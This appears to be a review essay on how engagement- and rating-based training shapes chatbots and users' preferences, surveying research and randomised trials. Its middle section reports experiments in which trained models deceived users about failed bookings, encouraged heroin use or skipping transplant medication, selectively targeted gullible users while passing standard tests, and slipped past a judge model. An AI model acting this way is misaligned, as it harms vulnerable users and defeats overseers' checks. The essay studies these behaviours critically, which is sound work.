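Krueger and colleagues found something similar on a simulated news site. With population-based training, users' interests drifted faster and further. They had built the site so that showing users an article always increased their interest in its topic, so the experiment doesn't test whether real readers' interests drift. But it suggests that selection between systems can speed up a drift that is already possible. As a remedy, the researchers kept moving each program between copies of its environment so that it would not benefit from its own earlier actions.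 This mostly worked in the simple game but not on the news site.

### Users who leave

People who dislike being manipulated can quit, which gives a company that wants to keep them a reason to stop. There is some evidence for this, as manipulative farewells from companion apps raise users' stated intention to quit (described in a later section). For influence of this kind, a longer horizon is safer. Clickbait gains clicks immediately but reduces trust later, so a recommender that optimises only for the next step will choose it, while one with a longer horizon may not. According to Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

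But departures deter only influence that users notice and come to resent, and Bob the conspiracy theorist doesn't resent the videos that converted him. Many users would also have to leave. In the thirty-day example, the relationship-seeking chatbot would have to drive away about 1.3% of its users every day, or nearly a third by the end of the month, before its total fell to that of a neutral chatbot that lost nobody.

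Krueger and colleagues distinguish between changing what users are interested in and changing who the users are. If everyone who finds the chatbot cloying gives up in the first week, average use among the remaining users will rise, though nobody's desires have changed. A company that tracked only this average could mistake the loss of users for an improvement in the chatbot.

Some people keep using chatbots for emotional support because they have no better option. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied 18 US adults who already used general-purpose chatbots this way. Participants worried about dependence and one-sided validation, but many continued anyway. Some could not afford therapy, and others did not want to burden their friends. One said, "I actually do wish I had somebody to talk this through, but I don't." The researchers recruited only people who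 used a chatbot for support at least once a week, so the study can't show how many others had tried one and stopped. But it suggests that the risk of losing users does little to restrain companies when those users lack other help, and these may be the users most open to influence.

### Subscriptions and satisfaction

A flat monthly fee is the most serious difficulty for the engagement version of the argument, because it rewards renewals rather than hours of talk. If both users in the thirty-day example pay $20 and renew, the company makes more money from the neutral chatbot, because 600 minutes cost less to run than 730. Making a user more dependent earns the company nothing once he is certain to renew.

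The formal argument still applies, because $R$ can stand for renewals instead of minutes. The relationship-seeking chatbot is profitable if it persuades enough people to renew who would otherwise have cancelled. Someone who feels distress when the chatbot is unavailable has a strong reason to keep paying, even if they use it for only ten minutes a day. Subscriptions therefore weaken the incentive to take up people's time, but may leave an incentive to make them attached to the chatbot.

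The strength of that incentive depends on what companies measure when they choose between versions of a model. Vecchione and colleagues describe general-purpose chatbots as optimised for engagement, but this is an assumption of their study, because they interviewed users and did not examine how the companies train their models.

Nor does rewarding satisfaction remove the problem, because the person who reports being satisfied is the person the system may have changed.

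### Which preferences should count

Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If training rewards the assistant for her future satisfaction, its best strategy may be to soothe her worries about her health. She ends up content with her diet, an outcome that would have horrified her when she made the first request.

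The same difficulty arises for a man who starts the month wanting to make friends and ends it preferring his chatbot. The month went badly by his original wants but well by his new ones. The formula above adds up each day's reward, judged by what he wants that day. It can also favour changing him, because he judges most of the days after his wants have begun to change.

Going by people's original wants is less safe than it may seem, because people often have good reasons to change. The paper imagines a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that served his original preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Original preferences can also justify changing someone. In another example, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. A system that serves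 this ambition will push him to become a poet and keep him one after he has come to hate it.

Another option is to ask what the person would endorse on reflection if they were well informed and thinking clearly. This fits the intuition that Bob's conversion was bad and Charlie's recovery would be good. But the developers would have to decide what each person would conclude, which requires an ethical judgement that can't be derived from the mathematics. Every number in the example could stay the same if the conspiracy videos were replaced with piano lessons that Bob hated at first and later loved. The model also can't directly represent people's wishes about their own wants, such as a lonely man's wish that he enjoyed parties.

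Carroll and his co-authors compare eight possible objectives and find that each either risks influence people would object to or is too cautious to be practical. The strictest allows a policy only if the person would prefer it to having no AI, judged from every state of mind they could end up in. In Bob's case, the only policy that passes is to do nothing. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without having solved this problem.

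### Penalising influence

Developers could try to remove the incentive to change what people want without settling which preferences are best. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) propose rewarding a recommender for the clicks it would be predicted to get if users still held their original opinions, so changing those opinions would not increase its reward.

This can go wrong in at least two ways. *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that developers usually build such predictions from the past clicks of people whom earlier recommendations may already have influenced, so the system could still adapt to how people are influenced. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) warns about proxies. If a user's mood and opinions change together, removing the incentive to change his opinions achieves little while the system still has an incentive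 to change his mood.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, calculate the reward as if the user's preferences had developed as they would have under some default action. This removes the system's incentive to steer those preferences, but it may still change them by accident. The method is safe only if accidental changes are unlikely to do harm. That may hold for someone who hears many points of view, but is less plausible for a lonely person who talks mainly to one chatbot.

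In a 2022 simulation, Carroll and colleagues tested a penalty by training the long-term recommender to score well by users' current tastes, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed if they had seen random recommendations. The penalty raised the score by original tastes from −0.08 to 6.21, but it lowered engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, below the short-sighted system's level. A company that adopted such a penalty could lose users' time to a competitor that did not.

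A penalty for changing what users want would also need a baseline for what they would want without the system. Random recommendations roughly approximate having no recommender, but random replies from a chatbot would not show what its users would want without it. Developers could instead compare users with similar people who have no chatbot, though they might have to follow both groups for months to learn how large a shift to penalise.

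## What models learn when they are trained to please users

According to the formal argument, a model trained on people's reactions will learn to exploit whatever makes them react well. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this prediction on language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025). They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

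### Training on simulated approval

In each round of training, the model held a batch of conversations with a second language model, which played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, then adjusted the model towards the first group and away from the second. They repeated this with the updated model until the ratings levelled off. They never reused an opening situation, so the model could not score well by memorising answers.

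The conversations took place in four settings. In the therapy setting, users described a temptation, such as drink, theft or violence, and gave high ratings to replies that supported giving in to it. One user was a chef who, after an overdose, had promised his wife he would stay off heroin. He was anxious because a food critic was coming that night, and the trained model told him that a small hit was a great idea.

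In the booking setting, the model tried to reserve something for the user, such as a flight or a table, but the booking tool always failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted it. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded. At other times it acted as if it had never tried to book, or cast doubt on whether the user should go.

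In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to do something harmful. One, a transplant patient, was thinking of skipping a dose of the drug that stops the body rejecting the new organ. The trained model suggested a little break from the pills, and when the patient reported skipping the dose, its reply expressed delight. The researchers had arranged for users who took the harmful action to have a good experience and give higher ratings, which rewarded the model for leaving out the dangers.

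In the political setting, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user's question implied. When one user suggested that violence was sometimes necessary, it agreed and cited Stalin as a leader who got things done.

Before this training, the model behaved well almost everywhere except in some advice conversations, although it already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful, so the result isn't limited to one small model.

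The experiment is better evidence of manipulation than of changed desires. The chef already wanted heroin, and the model learned to approve. Williams and colleagues call this "feedback gaming" because the model exploited flaws in how users give ratings. They reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as to a person's preferences. The advice setting comes closest to a preference shift, since those users were undecided at first and the model made them more likely to act. But the conversations had at most two rounds, which is too short to show that anyone's desires had changed permanently.

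### Singling out susceptible users

Most people would object if a therapist recommended heroin, so the researchers divided the users in the therapy setting into two groups. Susceptible users gave high ratings to replies that validated their harmful plans, while the others preferred sound advice. The model also received notes about each user, which stood in for a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. These notes described susceptible users as gullible or too reliant on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

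Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while behaving normally with everyone else. In one example, a user called Mateo wrote that he had yelled at his sous chef and snapped at his wife. When notes about him described him as independent, the model praised him for facing the problem and offered to look for its causes. When they described him as gullible, it answered the same message by saying that his wife should be more submissive and his staff more afraid of him.

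The model got the highest score by telling gullible users apart from others, although nobody had instructed it to look for them. Treating everyone the same way would have lowered its ratings from one group or the other.

In an earlier version of the paper, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) varied the clue and made half of the users susceptible. In one test the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to give harmful replies to people who liked red. It learned this faster than it had with the word "gullible", perhaps because that word made it more careful at first. In another test there were no notes and both groups opened with identical messages, so the model could distinguish them only by their response to its first reply. It made many mistakes. Its conversations turned harmful 75% of the time with susceptible users and 20% of the time with the others.

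These mistakes would matter more if susceptible users were rare. If they made up 2% of users and the model made mistakes at the same rates, it would give harmful replies to about 13 other people for every susceptible one, and those people's bad ratings would probably train the behaviour away. The 2% result therefore depends on the model having a clear sign of who is susceptible. A chatbot that remembers what a user has confided over months has more evidence of this than one that starts each conversation with no memory.

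### Why standard tests missed the change

The researchers tested their trained models with two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. In the first sycophancy test, the model answers quiz questions, and the researchers measure whether its accuracy changes when the user suggests an answer. In the second, the model gives feedback on a poem, argument or piece of mathematics, and they measure whether the feedback is more positive when the user claims to like the work. In the toxicity test, the model completes each unfinished sentence 25 times.

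The model that had learned to target 2% of users scored no worse than the original on tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Its score on the sycophancy quiz was 0.13, compared with 0.14 before the training, and it produced at least one toxic completion for 10% of the sentences, compared with 12% before. The same tests did detect a change when every therapy user was susceptible, with the quiz score rising to 0.21 and the toxicity figure to 18%. They missed the targeted behaviour because they contained no notes about gullible users to trigger it.

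Williams and colleagues suggest checking the model's replies in the kinds of conversation it was trained on. Only the developer can do this, because outsiders don't have those conversations.

### Safety data and a judge model

The researchers mixed standard safety examples into each round of training, up to 75% of the data, but this did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy setting. The added examples did improve test results. A therapy model trained with them scored 0.06 on the quiz and 4% on toxicity, both much better than the original model. A developer who relied on these tests would have concluded that the training had made the model safer.

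The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judge the training conversations and remove the harmful ones. This often helped, but no version of it solved the problem. In the booking setting, the filtering stopped the model from learning to lie about bookings, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead. One user wanted a pass for a film festival but worried about the subtitles. When the booking tool failed, the model suggested trying a short film or a trailer before buying tickets, without mentioning the error. The judge let such replies through even though it had been told that users could not see the errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

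The judge failed differently in the therapy setting. It identified and removed most of the blatantly harmful replies, but the model still learned to produce such replies from the borderline ones that remained. If training regularly rewards slightly indulgent replies over slightly firmer ones, it can make the model more indulgent than any single example. A judge might therefore be more useful for checking replies before they reach users. In the therapy and political settings, the replies the judge let through were much less harmful than the model's average reply.

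### The model's stated reasons

The researchers asked one of the therapy models to write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In an extreme test, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain a man would die in agony if he took methamphetamine. The model still recommended the drug in 19 of 20 attempts, sometimes reasoning that the doctors were wrong.

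In another case, the model reasoned that it should validate a user's beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy. Nothing in the training rewarded return visits, though this sounds like a plan to create dependence. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its reply, and the instructions in these tests strongly emphasized deep motives, so we can't conclude that the model meant to harm anyone or believed it was helping. But a developer who searched its reasoning for malice would usually have found concern for the user instead.

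### How far simulated users matter

The main weakness of the experiment is that the researchers invented the users' tastes. The instructions for a susceptible user with a spending problem, for instance, said that the user would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend. The experiment shows what training on such ratings does to a model, but not how many real people would give them. The measured rates of harm also depend on GPT-4o-mini's judgement of which replies were harmful.

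Williams and colleagues reply that their argument holds as long as a small minority of real users rate replies this way. That seems likely for milder kinds of validation, which the Chatbot Arena visitors mentioned earlier tended to prefer. It is less clear for replies that validate heroin use or violence, though users usually give a thumbs-up within seconds, long before they may regret following the advice.

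Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that training on human ratings could make models mislead their raters on factual and coding questions. Paid raters should be harder to exploit than users, because the model usually knows nothing about them individually and has to find tricks that work on raters in general.

The experiment provides little evidence about slow influence, such as the growing taste for company in the thirty-day example. The researchers tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was unstable and produced no more harm than training over one or two steps.

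### Engagement training on a companion app

In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues tested engagement training on real people. Most of the researchers worked for Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The chatbot they used was GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters that the company had further trained on novels.

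To make the chatbot more engaging, the company trained a second, smaller model rather than retraining the chatbot itself. The second model learned from past conversations to predict whether a user would keep talking after a given reply. For each user message, the chatbot drafted four replies and the app sent the one with the highest predicted chance of keeping the user talking. In other versions, the second model predicted whether the user would move on without pressing a button to ask for another reply, or whether the user would both do that and keep talking.

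The company assigned separate groups of new users to each version and followed them for 30 days. The table compares each version with the same chatbot without the second model.

| What the second model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
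| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These changes are relative, so if 10% of users would normally have been active on day 30, an increase of 30.3% would bring the figure to about 13%. The paper doesn't give the starting figure. Its abstract claims that conversations became up to 70% longer, but the largest gain in its results is 54%, and part of that came from switching to a different chatbot. Training the second model on more data produced a gain of 51% without changing the chatbot. The paper also has placeholders where some numbers should be, which is a reason for some caution about its exact figures.

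Even so, the trial shows that a company can keep more of its users by choosing replies according to how people behave. The version that aimed only at longer conversations did the least for retention, so a firm that relies on subscription renewals rather than advertising may have little reason to train for long conversations.

Behaviour was also more useful to the company than ratings. When the second model predicted whether a reply would get the top rating of four stars, conversations grew by only 1.2%, which could easily be due to chance. Users had given four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, so a top rating carried little information.

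These results don't establish that the app manipulated anyone. The researchers did not report what the chosen replies had in common or how the users fared. GPT-J often writes badly by today's standards, and choosing the best of four drafts may simply have given users better stories. Ordinary quality affected how long users stayed, since adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%.

Irvine and colleagues planned to go further by retraining the chatbot and the second model in turn on the latest conversations. This is close to the loop that Williams and colleagues simulated. They point out that one of the best-known reports of a chatbot encouraging a vulnerable person to harm himself involved Chai's platform. They suggest that engagement training could have contributed, but offer no direct evidence that it did.

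### The GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update of April 2025, described earlier, is better evidence that ratings can cause trouble in a mainstream product. OpenAI released it on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. According to the company, the new signal from users' ratings was only one of several changes that had each looked beneficial. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company released the update anyway.

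OpenAI changed several things at once, so it is impossible to tell from the episode how much of the sycophancy came from ratings. The company partly blames the ratings but has not published an experiment that isolates their effect.

The update was sycophantic towards users in general, which is probably why the company heard about it so quickly. If it had flattered only the few users who welcomed flattery, as the model in the 2% experiment did, complaints might have taken much longer. But some users valued GPT-4o's manner enough to grieve when they eventually lost access to it, as a later section describes.

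### Warmth without ratings

A company can also make a model more sycophantic without collecting any feedback. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, took 3,667 exchanges from real chatbot conversations and rewrote the replies to sound warmer while keeping their content. They then trained Llama-8B, Llama-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o to imitate the rewritten replies.

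The researchers tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, medical questions and conspiracy theories. The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points, with increases ranging from 4.9 points on trivia to 8.6 on medical questions. The paper's abstract gives a much larger increase of 10 to 30 points.

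The warm models did worse when users seemed vulnerable. When the researchers added a sentence expressing sadness to a question, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 percentage points higher than the original models', compared with 6.8 points higher for the same questions without that sentence. When users stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points, and it grew to 12.1 points when they also expressed an emotion.

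Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether any retraining would have raised error rates by training two of the models on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be cold and direct. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so warmth seems to be responsible for the warm models' extra errors. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but accounting for length barely changed the result. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

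One explanation is that models learn from human writing, and people who are trying to be kind often soften the truth or leave it out. Whatever the cause, a company that tries to build a friendly companion could end up with one that agrees with a sad user's mistaken beliefs, even if the company never measures engagement. Removing thumbs-up ratings from training would not prevent this. The result also fits Yang and colleagues' finding, described earlier, that models were sycophantic before preference training.

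The questions in these tests all had correct answers. The man who complains to his chatbot about a colleague may be asking a question that has no correct answer, and a comforting reply might still be a good one. The study gives reason to suspect that a warm model would side with him too readily, but it did not test advice about relationships.

### The rise in relationship-seeking

Chatbots increasingly act like friends. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 prompts to each of 100 leading models released from 2023 to 2025, and had GPT-4.1 score the replies from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking. The scores rose by an average of 0.95 points a year (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21). The median model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as a version of Llama-3.1-70B that the researchers had adjusted 28% of the way from its normal behaviour to the strongest setting in their trials on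 people.

The scores depend on a single AI judge, which may not rate friendliness as people do. The cause of the trend is also unclear, since it could have come from training on ratings or from a deliberate choice to give assistants more personality. To attribute it to the engagement incentive, one would need to show that models from firms that train on engagement changed more than the others.

The data end with models released in 2025, so they cannot show whether the rise continued into 2026. It can't continue at that rate for long, because scores would go from 5 to the top of the scale in little more than five years. The GPT-4o episode also gave companies a reason to curb it. Researchers could check whether they did by giving the same prompts to 2026 models and having the same judge score the responses.

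## Month-long randomised trials of chatbot use

Kirk and colleagues tested whether relationship-seeking chatbots affect the people who use them. They paid about 2,000 British adults to talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks, and gave some of them a more relationship-seeking version than others. Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

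### How a steering vector works

The simplest way to make a chatbot friendlier is to tell it to be friendly, but users can override such instructions. The researchers simulated users who asked the model to change its manner partway through a conversation, for example by telling a friendly model to act more like a tool. Models that had received written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. Participants in a trial could therefore have changed how their assigned version behaved by asking it to.

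The researchers therefore used a steering vector, which acts on the model's internal calculations. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list in a series of layers before it predicts the next piece. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which the researchers add to the activations at one layer:

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

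$h$ is the list of activations at layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B, $v$ is the steering vector, and $h'$ is the new list passed to the next layer. The multiplier $\lambda$ sets the strength and direction of the steering. At 0 the model behaves as usual, at 1 it is warm and personal, and at −1 it is cold and formal. When simulated users asked a steered model to change its manner, its score changed by less than a quarter of a point.

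To find $v$, the researchers had language models write about 16,000 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They adjusted only $v$, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, until adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and the other less likely, and subtracting it did the opposite. In a preliminary test, 297 people rated the model as steadily more relationship-seeking as $\lambda$ rose, and its replies remained coherent.

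Raising $\lambda$ from −1.5 to 1.5, a somewhat wider range than the trial used, also raised the model's average score on sycophancy tests from 37% to 89%. People who got a friendlier chatbot therefore probably got a more flattering one too, and the trial can't separate the effects of friendliness from those of flattery.

### The design of the trial

The researchers randomly assigned each of the 2,028 participants to one of five values of $\lambda$ (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), with about 400 people at each. They also randomly assigned half of the participants to discuss emotional and personal matters, such as their health or relationships, and half to debate British government policy. Half of the participants had a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier conversations, while the other half had one that started afresh each day.

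Each session lasted five to ten minutes. Participants then rated how likeable, engaging and helpful the chatbot was, and every Friday they answered questions about their attachment to it. Before and after the month they filled in standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and wellbeing. About 91% of those who began the conversations finished them, and dropout rates were similar across chatbot versions.

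In a parallel trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and returned about a month later to answer questions. The researchers also randomised the versions within this trial, but they did not randomise which trial people joined.

Participants received a fixed wage for conversations on a fixed schedule, so the trial can't show whether a friendlier chatbot makes people use it more, which is the effect a company training for engagement would care about. Most of its results also compare the two positive values of $\lambda$ with the two negative ones, so a difference could mean that the friendly versions drew people in, that the cold versions put people off, or both.

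### How the appeal faded

At the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by about 0.17 points a session while ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19. The relationship-seeking versions never had a clear lead in helpfulness.

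This is a problem for developers who train models on ratings of single exchanges, because people's ratings of a friendly chatbot after a first conversation overstate how much they will enjoy it a month later. To please long-term users, developers might do better with a more reserved model than the one people rate highest at first.

Extreme friendliness was also less popular than moderate friendliness. Engagement ratings, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked when $\lambda$ was around 0.5. They were lower at 1, where the chatbot expressed a lot of emotion and claimed to have personal experiences. The median model released in 2025 scored about the same as a $\lambda$ of 0.28, so commercial chatbots could still become somewhat more appealing by becoming friendlier.

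Memory, which companies advertise as a way to make chatbots more personal, had no detectable effect on how engaging or likeable people found the chatbot, although participants noticed it. Even participants whose chatbot had no memory rated the relationship-seeking versions 13 points higher, out of 100, for how tailored they felt, so a friendly manner may be enough to make people feel that a chatbot knows them.

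### Attachment and the wish for more

Each week, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." Kirk and colleagues call this separation distress and use it to measure wanting. Agreement was 6 points higher with relationship-seeking versions than with relationship-avoiding ones. Participants also felt more understood by the relationship-seeking versions (by 10 points), relied on them more (by 2.7) and were more comfortable telling them personal things (by 2.5).

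Separation distress rose in every group over the month, by about 1.9 points a week on average, even though participants felt less and less understood. Most of the rise came in the final week, when they were about to lose the chatbot. This may reflect attachment, but people are often a little sad when something ends, even if they haven't come to need it. Comparing the chatbot versions gives better evidence, because everyone faced the same ending. Distress rose slightly faster with friendlier versions, though the difference was only just larger than chance would readily explain.

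At the end of the month, the researchers asked participants to rate how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future. After adjustment for their answers at the start, the relationship-seeking versions raised these ratings by 5.8 points out of 100 compared with the relationship-avoiding ones. Talking about emotional subjects raised them by 7.5 points compared with debating policy. In the single-session trial, neither the chatbot version nor the topic had a clear effect a month later.

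This is fairly direct evidence that AI systems can influence people's desires. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so the difference in what people wanted probably came from the chatbot. But the difference was modest and concerned a stated intention, and the researchers did not check whether participants went on to download a companion app.

In the one test of behaviour, the researchers told participants that the chatbot's servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye or finish at once for the same pay. 44% said goodbye. The relationship-seeking versions did not produce significantly more goodbyes than the relationship-avoiding ones, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. About 16% of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. Some of the goodbyes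 may have been ordinary politeness.

### Wanting more while liking less

According to the theory of wanting and liking, dependence could appear as a growing desire for something a person enjoys less and less. The researchers looked for this pattern by fitting two trend lines to each participant's answers, one for how likeable and engaging they found the chatbot and one for separation distress. They sorted people by whether each line went up or down.

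| | Separation distress rose | Separation distress fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers describe the 23% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less as showing signs of dependency. To express how much the chatbot's manner contributed, they used the number needed to harm, a measure from epidemiology. It is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one additional person to be affected, and it equals one divided by the difference in risk:

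$$\text{NNH} = \frac{1}{p_{\text{exposed}} - p_{\text{unexposed}}}$$

For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the pattern, a difference of about 4 percentage points. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that roughly 25% of people with a relationship-seeking version showed the pattern, against 21% of people with a relationship-avoiding one. Emotional topics also led to about one more case per 23 people than political topics did.

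The effect was larger for the combination that most resembles a real AI companion. The outcome occurred in roughly 27% of people who discussed emotional subjects with a friendly version, against 18% of those who debated policy with a cold one. This difference of about 9 percentage points corresponds to a number needed to harm of 11.

These figures imply that about a fifth of people showed the pattern even when the chatbot was cold, so relationship-seeking can't explain most of the 23%.

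It is also doubtful whether the pattern amounts to harm. The classification depends only on whether each of the two lines rises or falls, so it includes someone who became slightly less enthusiastic and was a little sadder in the last week. On average, distress rose in every group, while liking fell for the friendly versions and rose for the cold ones. Some people would therefore move into the "dependency" group just because a manner they first found appealing wore off, even if they could do without the chatbot as easily as before.

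The tests behind these figures were one-sided, meaning they could detect only an increase in the pattern, not a decrease. This makes a result look stronger than it would in an ordinary two-sided test. For relationship-seeking alone, the probability of seeing so large a difference by chance was 0.025, which would be about 0.05 in a two-sided test, right at the conventional limit. The combined result is more secure because its probability of 0.002 would rise only to about 0.004, still far below that limit.

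### Effects on health

The relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood immediately after a conversation slightly more than the cold ones, but this advantage shrank over the month. They had no detectable effect on emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and wellbeing, or on social health, which combined loneliness and social connection. The estimated differences were 0.00 and 0.04 standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals within 0.10 of zero. A large benefit or harm to the average participant is therefore unlikely over this period, though a few people could have fared badly without noticeably changing the average.

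People who spent the month discussing emotional subjects ended it with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this difference arose because the policy debates helped people, not because the emotional conversations harmed them. Compared with people who had a single session, those who debated policy had better emotional health by 0.09 standard deviations, while those who discussed emotional subjects had about the same.

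That comparison is weak. It is not randomised, and the confidence interval printed beside the 0.09 runs from 0.08 to 0.25, so one of those numbers is probably a misprint. Still, it is the closest the study comes to a comparison with people who did not use the chatbot.

The trials, which ran in spring 2025, also used an open model from 2024 that was much smaller than the leading commercial models at the time. A more capable chatbot's appeal might fade more slowly.

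### Nine versions of ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the other large month-long trial, whose questionnaires on dependence earlier sections mentioned. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks, and the participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The trial had nine conditions. A third of the participants typed, a third spoke to a neutral voice, and a third spoke to a more expressive one. Within each of these groups, the researchers asked some people to discuss personal subjects and others to discuss impersonal ones, and let the rest talk about anything they liked.

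The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. An early version of the paper, from March 2025, reported some differences between conditions, including an apparent benefit of voice over text for light users. The latest version, from October 2025, reports that the assigned condition had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse regardless of condition, but this is only a correlation.

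The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether a month of using ChatGPT made everyone slightly lonelier. For the same reason, the finding that voice is no worse than text doesn't show whether a lonely person should use either.

The trial may also have missed small differences between the conditions. About 327 people discussed each kind of subject. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.22 standard deviations, before adjusting for people's starting scores. A difference half as large would usually go undetected.

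### Whom people would rather confide in

In June 2026, some of the same researchers, with colleagues in business and psychology, published another result from these 981 people. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analyses participants' answers, at the start and end of the month, to a question about whether they would prefer to talk to a human or an AI about personal issues.

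At the start, participants preferred humans to AI. Among those who had daily five-minute conversations about personal subjects, the preference for humans had fallen by 10.3% after a month and the preference for AI had risen by 11.6%. Among those who could talk about anything, the changes were a 5.4% fall and a 9.5% rise. Preferences hardly changed among those who discussed impersonal subjects.

The comparison between conversation topics helps rule out other explanations for the change. If people had warmed to AI because of the news or the novelty of being in a study, those who discussed impersonal topics should have changed as well. However, the paper does not report a statistical test of the differences between the groups.

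Shi and colleagues argue that people "stumble" into emotional reliance on AI. Someone asks for help with a tense email, mentions the quarrel behind it, receives a sympathetic reply and is more likely to confide in the chatbot next time. The group that could talk about anything best fits this account, since nobody told its members to bring up their problems. But the larger change occurred in people whom the researchers had told to discuss personal matters, so stumbling is unlikely to explain it.

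It is unclear whether the participants' desires changed, or only their beliefs. Someone who wants sympathy and good advice, and discovers that a chatbot is better at giving them than he had assumed, will prefer it more often while still wanting the same things. The researchers partly accept this, since they describe people as updating their beliefs about what AI can do. A preference shift in the stricter sense would require more, such as coming to find human sympathy less satisfying.

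In the same trial, the groups whose stated preferences changed most did not spend significantly less time with other people than the group whose preferences did not change. If the new preference lasts, it might later affect whom people call when they are upset, but a month was too short to show this.

### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tested the effects of AI use by having people stop. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from other devices.

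Over the two weeks, the people who went without AI became less lonely than the comparison group by 0.10 standard deviations. They also reported more in-person contact (by 0.18) and more social support (by 0.10). An effect of 0.10 is small, and would put the average person who gave up AI ahead of only about 54% of the comparison group. Giving up AI did not detectably change people's general wellbeing, emotional state or time spent working.

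Most of these people used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, and few used it for company. Only 3% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. The most likely explanation is that the chatbot takes over the small requests that bring people together. Some participants said that without it they had asked relatives for recipes or thought through ideas with colleagues. In written answers, about 8% described turning to people for something they would otherwise have asked an AI, and 42% reported little or no change in their social lives.

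If this explanation is right, a chatbot can make people lonelier without being friendly, manipulative or even interesting to talk to. The result therefore supports the worry that AI could weaken social ties, but only weakly supports the more specific worry that AI exploits the desire for intimacy.

There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. The participants knew they were giving up AI and may have expected to become more sociable. The bonus was $80 for managing 14 days and $5.71 for one day. About 86% of the group that gave up AI for two weeks completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the comparison group, and lonelier or happier people may have been more likely to drop out of one group than the other. Reweighting the data to allow for this gave similar results, but it can correct only for differences that the researchers measured.

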